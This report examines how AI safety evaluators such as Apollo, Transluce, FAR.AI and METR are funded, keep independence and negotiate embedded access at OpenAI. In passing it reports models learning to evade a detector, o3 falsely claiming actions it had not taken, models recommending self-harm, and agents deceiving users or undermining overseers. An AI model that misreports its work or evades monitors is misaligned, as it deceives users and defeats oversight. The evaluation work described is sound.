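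Apollo does seem to have lost one important line of research, interpretability. In December 2024 it had an interpretability team and hoped to become the leading center for such work outside the AI developers. In July 2026 its team page showed no interpretability group and no longer listed Lee Sharkey, who had led the work. The change to a public benefit corporation may have had nothing to do with this. Apollo had been looking for a large funder for its interpretability plans and may not have found one, and the team could have left well before the change.

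### Watcher and the worry about talent

Apollo's product, Watcher, monitors coding agents. Apollo introduced it in February 2026 with the technology company Tailscale. Watcher scores each action an agent is about to take, lets routine ones through and blocks dangerous ones, such as revealing a password or publishing private code. It also analyzes past sessions for failures that nobody noticed at the time. Businesses already have a reason to want this, and Apollo hopes to use the same methods against agents that deceive their users or undermine the people overseeing them. Apollo says it uses feedback from real deployments to improve its monitors.

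The company planned to serve businesses at the forefront of building or using agents first, and then adapt its tools for a broader market. Later in 2026, anyone could install the product for free, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*. This looks a little like the drift toward ordinary customers that Hobbhahn described, but he was worried about companies spending their time on weaker models. Watcher's users run agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which are built on some of the most advanced models, so the product has stayed fairly close to the research so far.

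On its homepage, *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*, Apollo reports that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (small pieces of text) a month for growing technology companies and multinationals. Because the basic product is free, this usage is weak evidence of income. Apollo has not published Watcher's revenue or its number of paying customers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the product helps fund the research or itself depends on investors' money.

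It is just as hard to measure where the talent is going. Apollo had about 36 staff in July 2026, and most of the technical staff had the title "Member of Technical Staff", whatever they worked on. The monitoring team has a research half and a product half. Apollo has advertised for several engineers to work on Watcher, but it has also been hiring for research on scheming, in London and at its new San Francisco office. Growth in both areas is compatible with Hobbhahn's warning, which was about what happens when a company can no longer afford both.

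Apollo has probably not had to make that choice yet. It raised its seed round less than a year ago, and a seed round often funds a startup for one to two years. The next investors will want to know how much Watcher earns. If it earns less than they hoped, Apollo will find it easy to justify moving researchers to the product as the only way to keep the research going.

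## Transluce and FAR.AI: nonprofit funding and independence from AI developers

Transluce and FAR.AI are both 501(c)(3) nonprofits, so neither has investors who might press it to put product work before research. Both sell services and have to decide how much money to take from the companies they study. Transluce gets more than a third of its income from those companies' employees.

### What the two nonprofits do

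FAR.AI, a research organization in California, spent most of 2022 as a fiscally sponsored project and set up its own nonprofit that October. It does technical research on making AI systems trustworthy and supports other people in the field. Its researchers found the setups mentioned earlier in which models learned to evade a detector. FAR.AI relies on donations because it wants to stay independent and work on problems that for-profit developers neglect. It also consults for companies, governments and other nonprofits, and it publishes its tax filings on its website.

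Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann started Transluce in October 2024. Steinhardt, who also leads an AI safety group at the University of California, Berkeley, runs it. AI agents produce far more text than people can read, so Transluce builds AI tools to read it. Its main product, Docent, finds strange or unwanted behavior in records of an agent's work. Transluce also trains "investigator" models to search for prompts that bring out rare behavior in another model. Using these models, Transluce found that openly available models sometimes recommended self-harm to users. When Transluce tested OpenAI's o3 before its release, the model repeatedly claimed to have taken actions for the user that it hadn't taken.

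In an appeal for donations on Manifund, Transluce said it relies on philanthropy so that it can develop its tools in public, where outsiders can check them, and keep doing public-interest work when customers would rather pay for something else. It wanted to raise $11 million for the year, $2 million of it through Manifund, and planned to spend 60% of the money on expanding its research.

Transluce said in an undated appeal that about 20% of its funding was earned revenue, which it hoped to turn into "a sustainable business". Supporters were commenting on the appeal by about December 2025. Transluce did not name its customers, though it mentioned working as a contractor for the European Union's AI Office.

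The money probably didn't come from the leading developers. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, the organization received no revenue from AI developers in 2025 and had never carried out a paid evaluation. The likely sources are software and technical advice for governments and other businesses. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both used Docent, apparently without paying Transluce for it in 2025, so Transluce's donors have been subsidizing two very rich companies, which is hard to avoid when an organization gives its tools away.

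### Two sets of rules for developers' money

FAR.AI tries to prevent that kind of subsidy by charging for-profit developers market rates where practical. It gives discounts to nonprofits and public bodies and may work for them for free. It also caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10% of its total each year.

Under this cap, FAR.AI can take at most $1 from developers for every $9 it raises elsewhere, so losing all of the developers' money would cost it at most a tenth of its budget. FAR.AI could survive that loss, so it can risk displeasing a customer. The cap also prevents it from growing mainly by selling to developers, however much they want to buy.

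Transluce has no cap and relies mostly on disclosure.

| | FAR.AI | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from developers | Up to 10% of annual revenue | Allowed, with no cap |
| Price for developers | Market rate where practical | No rule stated |
| Income it discloses | Share from consulting for for-profit developers | Shares from developers and from their employees |
| Paid work | Discloses when paid consulting informed a publication | Labels paid evaluations and requires developers to do so too |
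| Publication | Keeps the right to publish insights that reveal nothing confidential | Refuses funding that gives the funder editorial control |
| Staff with a large financial interest in a developer | No rule in its consulting policy | May not evaluate that developer's systems |

FAR.AI can sign non-disclosure agreements, which often prevent it from commenting on tests of unreleased models. It has turned down contracts that restricted its rights, and it won't sign anything that limits what it may say about models already available to the public. If it finds that an unreleased model gives useful help with making a weapon, the developer may be able to keep that result secret. FAR.AI can test the model again after release and publish what it finds, but by then people are already using the model.

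FAR.AI may also hold back a finding to prevent harm, for instance until a developer has fixed a vulnerability. It won't do so just to protect a company from its competitors.

### Gifts from developers' employees

In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were all unrestricted donations, so the donors could not tell Transluce what to study. If Transluce's revenue equaled its $11 million target, the combined 38% would be about $4.2 million.

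FAR.AI's cap would probably not count gifts like these, because it covers for-profit developers and charities acting on their behalf, and an Anthropic engineer who gives away her own shares is neither. Transluce could therefore have adopted the cap in 2025 and complied with it, since 0% of its funding would have counted. If Anthropic matched an engineer's donation, the matching money probably would count.

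A cap that included gifts from developers' employees would shrink Transluce's budget by 31% if its other income stayed the same, because it could keep only enough of the capped donations to equal about 7% of its old revenue. FAR.AI has not promised to publish the share it gets from developers' employees, and the public version of a charity's tax filing doesn't have to name its donors. Transluce may look more dependent on these employees partly because it discloses more about their donations.

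Even Transluce's figures leave out some relevant donors. They count only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so they exclude an engineer who left a month earlier with valuable shares, an outside investor in an AI company, or a foundation that such an investor funds.

Transluce holds no shares in AI developers, but its income still depends on their value. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value and its employees gave half as much, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue. One critical report is unlikely to do that much damage to Anthropic, but it could more easily lead a donor not to give again. The risk depends on the number of donors, which Transluce doesn't include in its policy. Transluce would probably be less likely to lose all these donations at once if they came from forty engineers who each gave a little than if they came from a single rich donor.

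The gifts could also bias Transluce between competitors. Anthropic's employees gave about five times as much as OpenAI's, and Transluce has now agreed to assess OpenAI from the inside. The donors who fund a third of its work would have some reason to welcome a harsh report. Transluce's policy requires it to disclose, along with its results, any funding from a developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

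### Bak-Coleman's criticism and the safeguards

Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that disclosures like these don't make an evaluator independent. It criticizes the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce established. The Forum's twelve member organizations include METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI models could become dangerous or escape human control. The Forum had called on developers to choose "meaningfully independent" outsiders to work inside their companies as "embedded" evaluators.

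Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, that the charities create evaluators, and that staff move freely among all three. One METR board member, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and a nonprofit with links to their investors offered to inspect them. Using a test from METR's own conflict policy, he then asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less.

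He expects some readers to answer that the donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold their shares. He replies that his complaint is about the structure and how it looks to the public, whatever the individuals intend. He gives no example of a donor changing a finding. Without one, he can show that the public has grounds for suspicion, but not that the evaluations are wrong.

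Transluce's own figures support much of his argument, and its safeguards address only part of it. Unrestricted gifts and the ban on editorial control prevent donors from ordering a particular result. The staff rules keep people with a large personal stake out of the evaluation, and disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount what they read. But these safeguards would not replace the current donors if they left.

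The Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions of access, transparency and independence for outside evaluations. It requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and Transluce designed its policy to comply. The standard makes evaluators easier to compare, but the evaluators wrote it for themselves, and Bak-Coleman's doubts are about the same group.

A charity could reduce the problem by finding donors with no connection to AI, but few of them want to fund this work. Compulsory fees on AI developers might be better. The US nuclear regulator, whose resident inspectors are the model for embedded evaluators, gets most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but a power plant can't choose its inspector or stop paying after a bad report.

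### The four assessors at OpenAI

An AI developer can also restrict an evaluator that it doesn't fund, because it controls access to its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that evaluators needed the same access as a developer's employees. Evaluators had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

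Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" that September. Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for outside assessors, which include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named two companies, Apollo and Goodfire, and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce.

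*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's conditions in detail. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR also accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but developers have given it access and free use of their models.

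The table compares the terms for the four. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from partway through training.

| | Apollo (company) | Goodfire (company) | METR (nonprofit) | Transluce (nonprofit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None, under its general policy | None; OpenAI pays for computing |
| Duration | Four months | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Six weeks from early December |
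| Access | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and approved staff | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A few models, at least one of them internal-only, with their written reasoning; selected tests and records |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavorable | Specific terms not disclosed | Specific terms not disclosed | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
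| Publication | Two reports; may explain how limits affected them | Will publish findings as work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience | Specific terms not disclosed | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; may explain how limits affected it |

Goodfire's role is the least like an outside inspection. As described, its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, which supports Mowshowitz's view that the role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. This work may well make the models safer, but it gives the public less reason to treat Goodfire's conclusions as an independent check, particularly as OpenAI recently considered buying the company.

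Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticized the assessors' access in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, who can point out what an evaluator has missed, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

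Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way, though it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. This right to describe its own restrictions already seems to matter, since by early December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a definite conclusion, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). So Apollo, which has investors, was willing to criticize a customer publicly while still working inside it.

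### What legal form changes

Transluce's nonprofit status and refusal of payment did not get it better terms from OpenAI than Apollo got. Apollo has four months and plans to report on how OpenAI uses its models internally, while Transluce has six weeks and may publish results only on released models. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI may explain some of the difference, and Transluce intends to follow its pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. OpenAI could also redact much of what Apollo learns about internal models.

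The ban on publishing about internal-only models could make Transluce's report misleading. If OpenAI's tests for deception worked well on a released model but failed on a stronger one that OpenAI keeps for its own staff, Transluce could publish only the first result. Transluce can disclose the conditions it worked under and which requests for access OpenAI refused, so readers would know that something might be missing without knowing what it was.

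The full findings go to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Zico Kolter of Gray Swan chairs the committee, which can act on unfavorable findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly. But Transluce's policy counts the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer, so the full findings stay within the organization being assessed.

METR has had similar limits at Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. METR expects different terms in future. In METR's November report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying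 that this evidence could help other developers move faster. NPR noted that the report still raised concern in the field.

If Transluce became a company, OpenAI would still have the same control over access and redactions. Legal form does affect ownership. Because Transluce and METR are nonprofits, Anthropic could not have invested in them as it did in Goodfire. A developer could still hire a nonprofit's staff or give it money.

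Donations also make it easier to work without a developer's permission. METR lists three assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models that it carried out without the companies' involvement. This was possible because those Chinese developers let anyone download their models. They had no agreement with METR that let them ask for redactions, but they had no reason to pay for the work either. Donors can fund more assessments of this kind, though not of models that developers don't release.
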